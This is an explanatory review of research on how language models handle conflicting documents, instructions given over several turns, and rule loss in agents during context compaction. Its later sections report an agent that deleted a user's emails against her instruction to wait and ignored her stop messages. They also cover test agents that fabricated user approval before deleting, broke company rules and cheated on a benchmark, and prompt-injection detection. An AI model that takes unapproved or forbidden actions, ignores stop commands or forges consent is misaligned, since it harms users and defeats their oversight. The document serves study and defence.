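Li and colleagues also showed in a simplified two-layer transformer that training can produce a head that does both jobs. This head can read the subject of the question and write a memorised answer, or read a word from the context and copy it. The memorised answer wins if

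$$e^{C_2}C_4>e^{C_1}C_3$$

where $C_2$ and $C_1$ set how strongly the head attends to the subject and to the word it could copy, and $C_4$ and $C_3$ how strongly it writes the corresponding answers. Different text can change these strengths and so reverse the result.

A head's role also depends on the output of earlier heads, so switching off more heads can work less well than switching off fewer. With coherent false passages, switching off the best three heads raised the right answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

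Li and colleagues therefore developed a method that runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few selected heads, and the second adds or subtracts scaled copies of them. Given coherent false passages about six kinds of fact, Gemma-2b answered correctly 0.2 per cent of the time on average. The two-run method raised this to 73.4 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for Jin and colleagues' method, which switches heads off. Jin and colleagues' method scored 88.1 per cent on capitals but zero on book authors.

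The labels "memory head" and "context head" are therefore useful when discussing a particular kind of prompt, but they don't name fixed types of component. Both repairs also need someone to decide in advance whether the model should favour its training or the document.

### Amplifying the document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which makes a model follow its document more closely without changing its parameters. For each new token, the model computes its logits once with the document and once without it. The method then combines them:

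$$p(y)=\text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{doc}}(y)-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{bare}}(y)\right]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{doc}}(y)$ is the logit of token *y* with the document, $\ell_{\text{bare}}(y)$ is the logit of *y* without the document, and α is the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0, the model answers normally.

The effect is easier to see in the lead *L* of the document's answer over the memorised one, measured in logits:

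$$L_{\text{new}}=L_{\text{doc}}+\alpha\,(L_{\text{doc}}-L_{\text{bare}})$$

The method measures how far the document moved the model towards its answer, then adds α times that movement again.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still says that the team has won two. Suppose the logit for "three" is 3 below the logit for "two" without the document and 0.5 below it with the document. The document then raises "three" by 2.5 relative to "two". With α = 1, context-aware decoding adds that 2.5 a second time, which puts "three" ahead by 2.

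Suppose the document wrongly says that Argentina has won four World Cups, and shifts "four" by the same amount. Then "four" leads by 2. The formula doesn't account for whether the document is right, so the same shift that corrected the first error causes one here.

The test that Shi and colleagues used for conflicting knowledge can't reveal this harm, because it replaces the right answer in a document with a random name and scores repeating that name as correct. On this test, the method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. That is an improvement only if the user wants to know what the document says rather than what is true. The method also helped with unaltered documents, raising the same model's score from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent.

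### The cost when the document is wrong

Pham Van and Tran measured both effects by asking the same questions with correct and false facts from Wikidata. In 267 cases, Llama-3.1-8B knew the answer but the context was false. It gave a wrong answer in 19.9 per cent of these cases with an ordinary prompt and in 47.9 per cent with context-aware decoding. It was right in only 11 to 13 per cent with either method. With the ordinary prompt it mostly declined to answer, and amplifying the context turned many of these refusals into wrong answers.

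A variant called AdaCAD sets α according to how much the model's predictions differ with and without the context. It gave wrong answers in 69.7 per cent of the same cases. The difference between the predictions doesn't indicate whether the context or the model's training is right. With false contexts, the average α was 0.375 when the model had learned the correct answer in training and 0.367 when it hadn't.

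When the context was correct, AdaCAD did better than any other method in the comparison. Its score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 66.8, compared with 55.7 for the ordinary prompt. Whether amplification is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the documents are right. If π is the share of correct documents, a method with a fixed preference has an expected score of

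$$S(\pi)=\pi S_{\text{right}}+(1-\pi)S_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose one method scores 65 with correct documents and −60 with false ones, while a more cautious method scores 55 and −20. The first is better only if more than 80 per cent of the documents are correct.

Pham Van and Tran's own system lets the user set π. The model writes notes on the question from what it learned in training, a small trained network estimates how reliable these notes are, and a classifier picks an answer or gives none. The system raised Llama's score from 27.5 to 35.0 when a quarter of the contexts were correct, a quarter were false and the rest were incomplete or contradictory.

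On ClashEval, which was not used for development, the system beat the ordinary prompt by 11 points. But a method that ignored the document and often declined to answer did even better, because 89 per cent of the documents were false. The system did worse than an ordinary prompt on questions about housing law, where the second model tested, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, usually hadn't learned the answer in training. In practice, users may also lack a good estimate of π.

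### False documents and the models of 2026

Recent commercial models still adopt false claims from documents. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They chose 86 questions about psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, then had a language model write documents supporting a plausible wrong answer to each.

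On multiple-choice versions of these questions, the models usually chose the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the other models did. Across these and two older sets of questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

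Luo and colleagues also gave the models writing tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the claim more often than the other models did, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. As the false claims became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged them fell from nearly all to about a quarter. This resembles ClashEval's result for small alterations, although the models, not experts, rated the plausibility. The study tested whether models would accept a false document, but not whether they would accept a correct one that contradicted something false they had learned in training.

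### Sources and dates

Luo and colleagues gave models the same false claims in casual posts, encyclopedia articles and formal documents such as scientific papers. Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly responded to the format, becoming less willing to do the task the more authoritative the document looked. The formal versions also contained more invented detail, which may have made the false claims easier to recognise.

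*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 13 models ranked sources in a consistent order of credibility when two documents disagreed. It used invented facts to exclude the influence of trained knowledge, so it doesn't show whether a reputable source can override what a model learned in training.

A document's date should help when a fact has changed. A page from August 2026 is better evidence of the current world champions than anything a model learned before the final. But a search may return old pages along with new ones, and the old ones can reinforce outdated knowledge. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one statement that agreed with its training and one that did not, its answer matched its training 97.6 per cent of the time. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) describes the same tendency in other models, especially larger ones.

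Training a model on newer text does not always stop it from giving outdated answers. According to *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), a model can have learned both the old and the new fact and still give the old one by default. It is unclear how much current models use a document's date to decide whether the document should replace what they learned in training.

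## Instructions that arrive over several turns

People often begin with a short request and add details over several messages. By the time the model has everything it needs, its context also contains its replies to the incomplete request, including any wrong guesses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do worse when they receive an instruction this way than all at once. The simulated users add details but never revise a fact.

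### Splitting an instruction

In one GSM8K problem, Jay builds 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. He loses 8 an hour and so gains 12, which makes the answer 5 hours. Laban and colleagues split the problem into five pieces:

- How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
- He is preparing to fight his sister.
- He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
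- He wants 60 in total.
- Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

The first piece always gives the overall goal, and the others make sense in any order. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and sees all the pieces. In each turn (one user message and the model's reply), it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that best fits the conversation so far and rephrasing it. If the tested model asks a question, the simulated user can answer with the relevant piece, but nobody tells the model that more details will follow.

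The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out. The model gets credit for its best answer in the whole conversation (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, conference version).

Splitting a problem into pieces also rewords it, so the researchers included a control in which the model receives all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. If a model succeeds with the list but fails in the conversation, the problem is the gradual delivery rather than the rewording.

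The experiment tested 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks with 90 to 120 instructions each. Ten runs per instruction and condition produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
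| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Write commands for software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve a school mathematics problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces arrived one at a time. Laban and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 90 to 65 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Those averages are lower, at about 67 for the original instructions and 40 for the conversations, partly because captions and summaries score low even in a single message. The average relative loss was 39 per cent. When all the pieces arrived in one message, models kept 95 per cent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

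Multiple turns alone don't cause the problem. When GPT-4o translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, it did no worse than when it received the whole document at once, because new sentences did not change the translation of earlier ones. In the other tasks, where a late detail can change the entire answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when the researchers split an instruction into only two pieces.

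### Best runs and worst runs

A model samples its words partly at random, so repeated runs of the same instruction give different results. Laban and colleagues used this variation to separate a model's best-case ability, which they call aptitude, from its unreliability, the spread between good and bad runs. If *S* is the set of scores from repeated runs of one instruction and $P_n$ the *n*th percentile, then

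$$A=P_{90}(S),\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

Both measures are averaged over all instructions. The next table adapts the paper's example of ten instructions with ten runs each, where every run scores either 0 or 100.

| Results | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Three solved in 6 runs, six in 7 runs, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
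| Three always solved, five in 6 runs, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The last three rows have the same average. In the second row, the model has lost the ability to solve some problems, while in the third it can still solve nine of them but often doesn't. (Laban and colleagues give an unreliability of 60 for the last row, but their definition gives 50.)

In the experiment, aptitude was on average 16 per cent lower in conversations than in single messages, while unreliability was 112 per cent higher. A model's good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

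These measures are coarse when an answer is either right or wrong. An instruction that a model solves in two of ten runs and one that it solves in eight both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that models can still solve most of the problems some of the time, but their chance of solving them in any one run may have fallen a lot.

### Four pastries the user never mentioned

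In one failed conversation, Llama-3.1-8B had to calculate total calories from six pieces of information. The correct answer was 85,000. The model's first reply, based only on the opening request, described four made-up pastries that had nothing to do with the user's problem. It interpreted the user's later details correctly, but in the fourth turn it also updated the information about the made-up pastries. Its calculation grew more complicated, and its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was only half of the total the user had asked for.

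The same pattern appears across many conversations. In the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. Their answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer than those written from a single message, which suggests that the models kept parts of earlier attempts.

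Laban and colleagues infer that models guess too early and then rely on their guesses. But the figures behind this inference are correlations, and some instructions may both invite an early guess and be harder to solve. They also compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, and found that conversations with shorter replies went better on five of the six tasks. Differences in difficulty can't explain that result. However, a conversation that goes wrong also continues for longer, and answers get longer as it continues, so long replies may be partly a result of failure.

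### Restating, less randomness and more reasoning

One possible remedy is to repeat what the user has already said. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, either restating everything once at the end or repeating all earlier pieces at every turn. The table shows average scores on the first four tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
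| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces restated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The restatement at the end recovered 44 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 52 per cent of GPT-4o's, but it requires knowing which message will be the last. Reminders at every turn recovered 31 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 18 per cent for GPT-4o.

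After the final restatement, GPT-4o had every piece of the instruction in one message, as in the control, yet it scored 14 points lower. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect their requirements in one message and start a new conversation.

Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling less random by favouring the most probable tokens, helped much less. Lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversations. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability in conversations did not fall. Even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0, unreliability in conversations stayed at about 30 for both models. Small numerical differences in the hardware can still change a token at temperature 0, and an early change can alter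 every later message.

More reasoning did not help either. Over several turns, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 kept 64 and 61 per cent of their single-message scores, close to the 15-model average of 61. Their replies were also about a third longer than those of the other models, which left more room for assumptions. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 still did badly in its thinking mode, but that rewriting the conversation as one explicit instruction helped.

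### Newer models

Laban later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six tasks and counted only the final answer. When instructions arrived over several turns, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so how well a model handles complete instructions doesn't show how well it will handle gradual ones.

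### The model's own replies as misleading context

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the suspected cause as an inequality:

$$p(\text{correct}\mid U_t,A_{t-1})<p(\text{correct}\mid U_t)$$

Here $U_t$ is everything the user has said up to turn *t*, and $A_{t-1}$ contains the model's earlier replies. If the inequality holds on average, a model would do better without its own replies in the context.

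*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder while keeping all the user's messages. This recovered part of the lost accuracy on mathematics problems split across turns. In some of the failed conversations, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer.

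In one real conversation from WildChat, a collection of chat logs, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code.

A second model checked 729 GPT-5.2 responses in such conversations and flagged 14.3 per cent for carrying over errors, assumptions or habits from earlier replies. Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new responses to the turns flagged for the three most common problems. The second model flagged none of the new responses, so the length of the context alone doesn't explain these problems, although a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context.

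Li and colleagues took completed conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models and six tasks, the average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instruction across turns. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 6.9 points with the single word and 6.8 when the word was repeated to match each original reply's length, so the benefit there did not come from shortening the context.

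The average is small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. Among conversations with a right or wrong outcome, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It raised scores by 22.3 points on writing commands for software tools but lowered them by 13.3 points on programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program can be useful. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its replies, so the inequality doesn't hold for every model and task.

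To find out which replies mattered, the researchers also replaced them one at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64 per cent of these conversations, replacing at least one reply improved the result. On average, 32 per cent of the replacements in a conversation helped, 58 per cent made no difference and 11 per cent made the result worse. A reply's distance from the final question barely predicted its effect. Some of the improvements may be due to chance, because when the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the strongest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

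*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's own mistakes also lead to more mistakes in tasks with a long series of steps, and that larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show this effect, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Reasoning did not help in Laban and colleagues' conversations, possibly because there the model also has to recognise that it doesn't yet have enough information.

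### What happens inside the model

Most of this evidence is behavioural. Replacing a reply and comparing the answers can show that the reply mattered, but not how it affected the computation. Li and colleagues also compared the residual stream of one open model, Qwen3-14B, at the user's later messages before and after replacing a reply. Within the same conversation, replacements that improved the answer changed the stream slightly more than those that made no difference to the answer.

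The researchers then restored the model's original internal state to see whether the improvement would disappear. On table captions, the results suggested that it did, but when they repeated the test with new examples, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. The amount of attention a reply received did not predict whether replacing it would help, and no other internal measure predicted this across all the tasks. No one has yet traced an early guess through particular attention heads to a wrong final answer.

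### Training a model to wait

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to handle instructions split across several turns. They first taught each model to wait or ask for missing details until it had enough information. This made the models too reluctant to answer, so they then trained each one to give the same final answer in a conversation as it gave when it received all the pieces at once. They did this by bringing the model's token probabilities in the two situations closer together.

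On mathematics, the training closed 75 to 100 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models already had the ability but failed to use it in conversations. The result doesn't show how much of the gap came from the models' own wrong guesses, because the training changed both when the models answered and how they used details from several messages.

### Whether a real user would do better

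The experiment may overstate the problem in some respects. Its simulated user never tells the model that it has made a wrong assumption, whereas a person reading about four unfamiliar pastries might well object, and the model could then start again. People also tend to give more information at the start. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that real users covered 56 per cent of what they wanted in their first message. A third of their messages only repeated earlier information, which may help in the same way as the reminders did.

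In other respects, the simulated conversation is easier than a real one. The simulated user always supplies every necessary detail and never changes its mind. The conversation also stops at the first correct answer, which a real user might not recognise as correct. Laban and colleagues therefore believe they underestimated the problem, but they did not test this with people.

Real users correct models, but this doesn't always work. The most common problem Huang and colleagues found in the WildChat conversations was that the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had corrected it or given new details. For example, when one user asked for a reflection on a piece of code, Qwen3-4B wrote another version of the code. None of these studies measured how often people get a correct answer after objecting to a wrong assumption, so the size of the loss with real users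 is still unknown.

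## An agent that stopped following its instruction

When a user adds details over several turns, the user's messages stay in the context. But on longer jobs, the software that runs a model often replaces older messages with a summary, which can leave out an instruction. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave this explanation after an AI agent started deleting her emails in February 2026.

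Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, calling software tools and using each result to choose the next step. She ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old emails from some accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

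Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about what happened next. The workflow had gone well on what she called her toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. In her screenshot, the agent runs commands to clear the inbox, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what was going on, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

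This explanation rests on Yue's account alone. Her screenshot shows the agent's commands but not the summary, so it can't confirm that the instruction was missing. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had made a "rookie mistake" after weeks of success with the toy inbox. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. The archiving job suggests another possibility, that the summary merged the two tasks and made clearing the new inbox look like work she had already approved.

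Reports also differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central says hundreds of emails, and TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) says more than 200. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says thousands, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says the whole inbox was gone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete emails. The posts that Willison reproduced give no number.

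### Why the stop messages may have failed

Compaction can't easily explain the ignored stop messages, because Yue sent them while the agent was already deleting. They may not have reached the model in time. The *Command queue* page of OpenClaw's documentation describes several ways to handle a message that arrives while the agent is working. In "steer" mode, the model receives the message once the current round of tool calls has finished. In "collect" mode, the message waits until the whole run ends. An older copy of the documentation, kept by the related project openskynet, lists "collect" as the default, and "steer" became the default later.

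The mode Yue's agent used is unknown. In "collect" mode, the model would have continued without seeing any of her messages. Even in "steer" mode, it could have seen them late, because one of the agent's commands had a comment about looping until everything old was gone, and a single command like that can run for a long time.

OpenClaw also has stop phrases, which the software recognises without calling the model. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). Both match messages in Yue's screenshot, although the release notes don't mention her. Before this change, the software may have queued them as ordinary messages.

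### How compaction removes a rule

An agent's context grows with every step, because it includes the model's messages and the result of each tool call. Compaction usually works like this:

1. The software counts the tokens in the history and compares them with a threshold.
2. When the count reaches the threshold, the software pauses the task and asks a model to summarise the history.
3. It starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to continue, often together with the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions.
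4. The model continues from this new context.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold for compaction at 90 to 95 per cent of the model's maximum context. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems often compact much earlier, because models become less accurate as their inputs grow. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information omitted from the summary no longer reaches the model in later steps. If the summary omits a rule, the model's attention heads can't retrieve it, however well the model handles long texts.

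Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that summaries of 100,000-token histories were only about 350 to 860 tokens long, and that histories a tenth as long produced summaries of nearly the same length. But a rule like Yue's is only about ten tokens long, so lack of space doesn't fully explain its loss. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the rule, although not in the way the user wanted.

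An agent can recover some lost information by rereading its files, such as checking the code to see which functions it has written. But a rule the user stated once in a message may exist nowhere else. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule usually stays lost unless the user repeats it.

### Re-creating the inbox

Wang and colleagues built a test based on Yue's case. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The inbox held about 157,000 tokens, and compaction began at 100,000. They used the summary prompt from Pi, a component of OpenClaw. After compaction, an automated user wrote messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

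The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule. The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so the result is less certain than it would be with 100 separate summaries.

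Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of these sessions, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The summary may also have changed the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions. Repeating the rule does not correct that false description.

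The experiment shows that compaction can produce the kind of failure Yue described, but not that it did so in her case. The experiment used a different inbox and an automated user that kept urging the agent on. The agent was also further into the job after compaction, when deletion might have seemed a more natural next step.

### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 rules, one at a time, into histories of about 100,000 tokens. One rule told the model to use metric units, and another told it to show drafts before sending them. The compaction methods kept 17 per cent of the rules on average. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its retention ranged from 6.7 to 98 per cent.

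Many of these histories were artificial. For the chat test, Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 separate conversations into each history, so a rule from the first message could easily look like part of a finished task. They therefore also used 126 rules that people had written in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer jobs. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three rules forbid it from copying the original, using the internet or basing its version on the original. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

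By the tenth compaction, an average of 1.93 of the three rules had been lost, so about 36 per cent survived. The first summary kept 69 per cent of the rules. If each later summary had the same independent chance of losing a rule, fewer than 3 per cent would have survived all ten rounds. The average probably combines very different results across models, since GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules in 80 per cent of its summaries and Opus never did.

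Compaction did less damage in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81 per cent of the users' 269 instructions. Summaries omitted 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction to wait is closer to the last two types.

These omissions are easy to miss because an agent can do its task well without the rules. When Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent, the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. An agent that loses a rule also doesn't always break it. On ProgramBench, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

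### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow rules after compaction. Each of nine tasks gave the agent a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company, and later asked it to do what the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke a rule while its full text was in their context. After compaction, they broke the rule in 30 per cent of cases on average, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they had never received the rule, they did what it forbade in 47 per cent of cases.

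Chen had three other models judge whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted contexts. By majority vote, it had survived in 18, and none of these led to a violation. When the rule was missing, the agents broke it 40 per cent of the time. Whether they broke it depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 per cent of cases when it continued from its own summary and in 53 per cent when it continued from DeepSeek's, although each figure comes from only 15 trials.

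Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing private data. A rule against deleting old newsletters is more like a company policy, because nothing in a model's training discourages deleting them.

Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which are more likely to omit rules. When the length limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules included in the summaries rose from 23 to 88 per cent, and violations fell from 28 to 7 per cent.

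*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening a context from that of losing the rules. Five models worked from a full history, a summary that kept all the limits on their actions, or a summary without those limits. The rate of what the paper calls loss of control was zero when the limits were present and rose substantially when they were missing. Keeping the limits in the summary worked better than repeating Yue's rule did for Wang and colleagues, perhaps because these summaries preserved the whole description of what the agent was allowed to do.

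### Keeping the rule in the context

Users can make a rule more likely to survive compaction by how and when they state it. In Wang and colleagues' test of tool-using agents, with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, calling a rule an important constraint raised its survival rate from 24 to 38 per cent. Timing mattered more, as summaries in the same setting kept 36 per cent of the rules from the first message and 80 per cent of those from the last message before compaction. Repeating a rule also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

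Keeping rules out of the part that the software summarises is more reliable. Chen notes that some agent frameworks leave the system message intact. When the system message contained the rule, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations of the same rule by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in the agent's memory. After the incident, Yue's agent replied that it had saved her instruction to its memory as a hard rule. Saving it there helps only if the software puts that memory back into the context after every compaction.

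Chen also had the software add the rule back after each compaction. With the rule restored, no model broke it, and the rules took up only about 47 tokens. The text to preserve was already identified in this test, but an ordinary conversation mixes lasting rules with requests that apply only once.

Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any lasting rule to a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. The lists kept 90 to 95 per cent of the rules in the three main tests. When an agent had to choose between following and breaking a rule, it followed the rule 93 to 96 per cent of the time, up from about 54 per cent, which is close to chance for two options. However, the rules in these tests were easy to recognise because they began with "For the rest of this session".

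*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) also describes a method that treats rules differently from other text. The method kept 80 per cent of the rules when it compressed agent configurations to a tenth of their length. LLMLingua-2, a general compression method, kept 2 per cent.

### When another instruction takes over

An instruction can also stop working while it is still in the context. An agent that sorts emails reads text written by strangers, some of which may be phrased as a command. The user's request and the emails reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model may treat a command in an email as part of its task. Researchers call this prompt injection when someone plants the command deliberately. Unlike a false fact in a document, which can make an agent's answer wrong, a planted instruction can change what the agent does. Nothing in Yue's account suggests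 that this happened in her inbox.

In *Attention Tracker* (2024), Hung and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives to the original instruction. In some heads, this amount falls when the text contains a planted instruction, which they call the distraction effect. To find these heads, they compared ordinary texts with texts that contained a simple planted instruction. They selected a head if

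$$\mu_{\text{normal}}-k\sigma_{\text{normal}}>\mu_{\text{planted}}+k\sigma_{\text{planted}}$$

where μ is the head's average attention to the original instruction, σ is the standard deviation and *k* sets how far apart the two groups must be. Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.50 of its attention in normal texts and 0.20 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both. With *k* = 2, the two sides are 0.40 and 0.30, so the head qualifies. If the standard deviation were 0.08, they would be 0.34 and 0.36, and it would not.

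The detector raises an alarm when the selected heads give too little attention to the original instruction. It needs no training on the kind of text it will check, and Hung and colleagues report that the same heads work across datasets and attacks. But it requires access to the model's attention weights, which users of commercial models don't normally have. Low attention also doesn't prove that the model will follow the planted text.

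When an agent reads a long but harmless document, the instruction's share of attention can also fall, so a threshold chosen for short texts may cause false alarms. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports what it calls the first test of the method in a realistic agent setting. It examines whether the heads and the threshold still work in new domains, and proposes replacing the single threshold with a trained classifier.

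Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The software labels each part of the context as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Training on examples where these sources conflict teaches the model to follow the developer over the user and to treat text from tools as information instead of commands. The model is then less likely to obey a planted instruction, but it still might.

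Such training can't restore a missing rule either. If a summary omits "don't action until I tell you to", the model has no user instruction to rank above the rest. In Chen's tests, rules in the system message survived because the software left that message unchanged, not because the model gave it a higher rank. An attention detector also needs the original instruction to be in the context, because it measures how much attention that instruction receives.

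### Approval enforced by software

In Wang and colleagues' inbox, the deletion tool ran as soon as the model called it, so the instruction to wait was the only safeguard. Software can enforce the same condition. Whenever the model requests a deletion, the software recognises the type of action, shows the user which emails it would affect, and deletes them only after the user confirms.

This check doesn't depend on attention, because the software applies it to the action the model requests, not to the text that led to the request. It works the same way whether a summary dropped the user's rule, a planted instruction displaced it or the model misread it. The confirmation must come directly from the user, for example through a button the agent can't press, because the agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment wrote its own approval.

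Restricting permissions can be simpler still. If an agent only has to suggest deletions, the user can give it an account or tool that can read emails but not delete them. Yue's final remedy, killing the processes, also worked outside the model, so it stopped the agent whether or not the model had read her messages.

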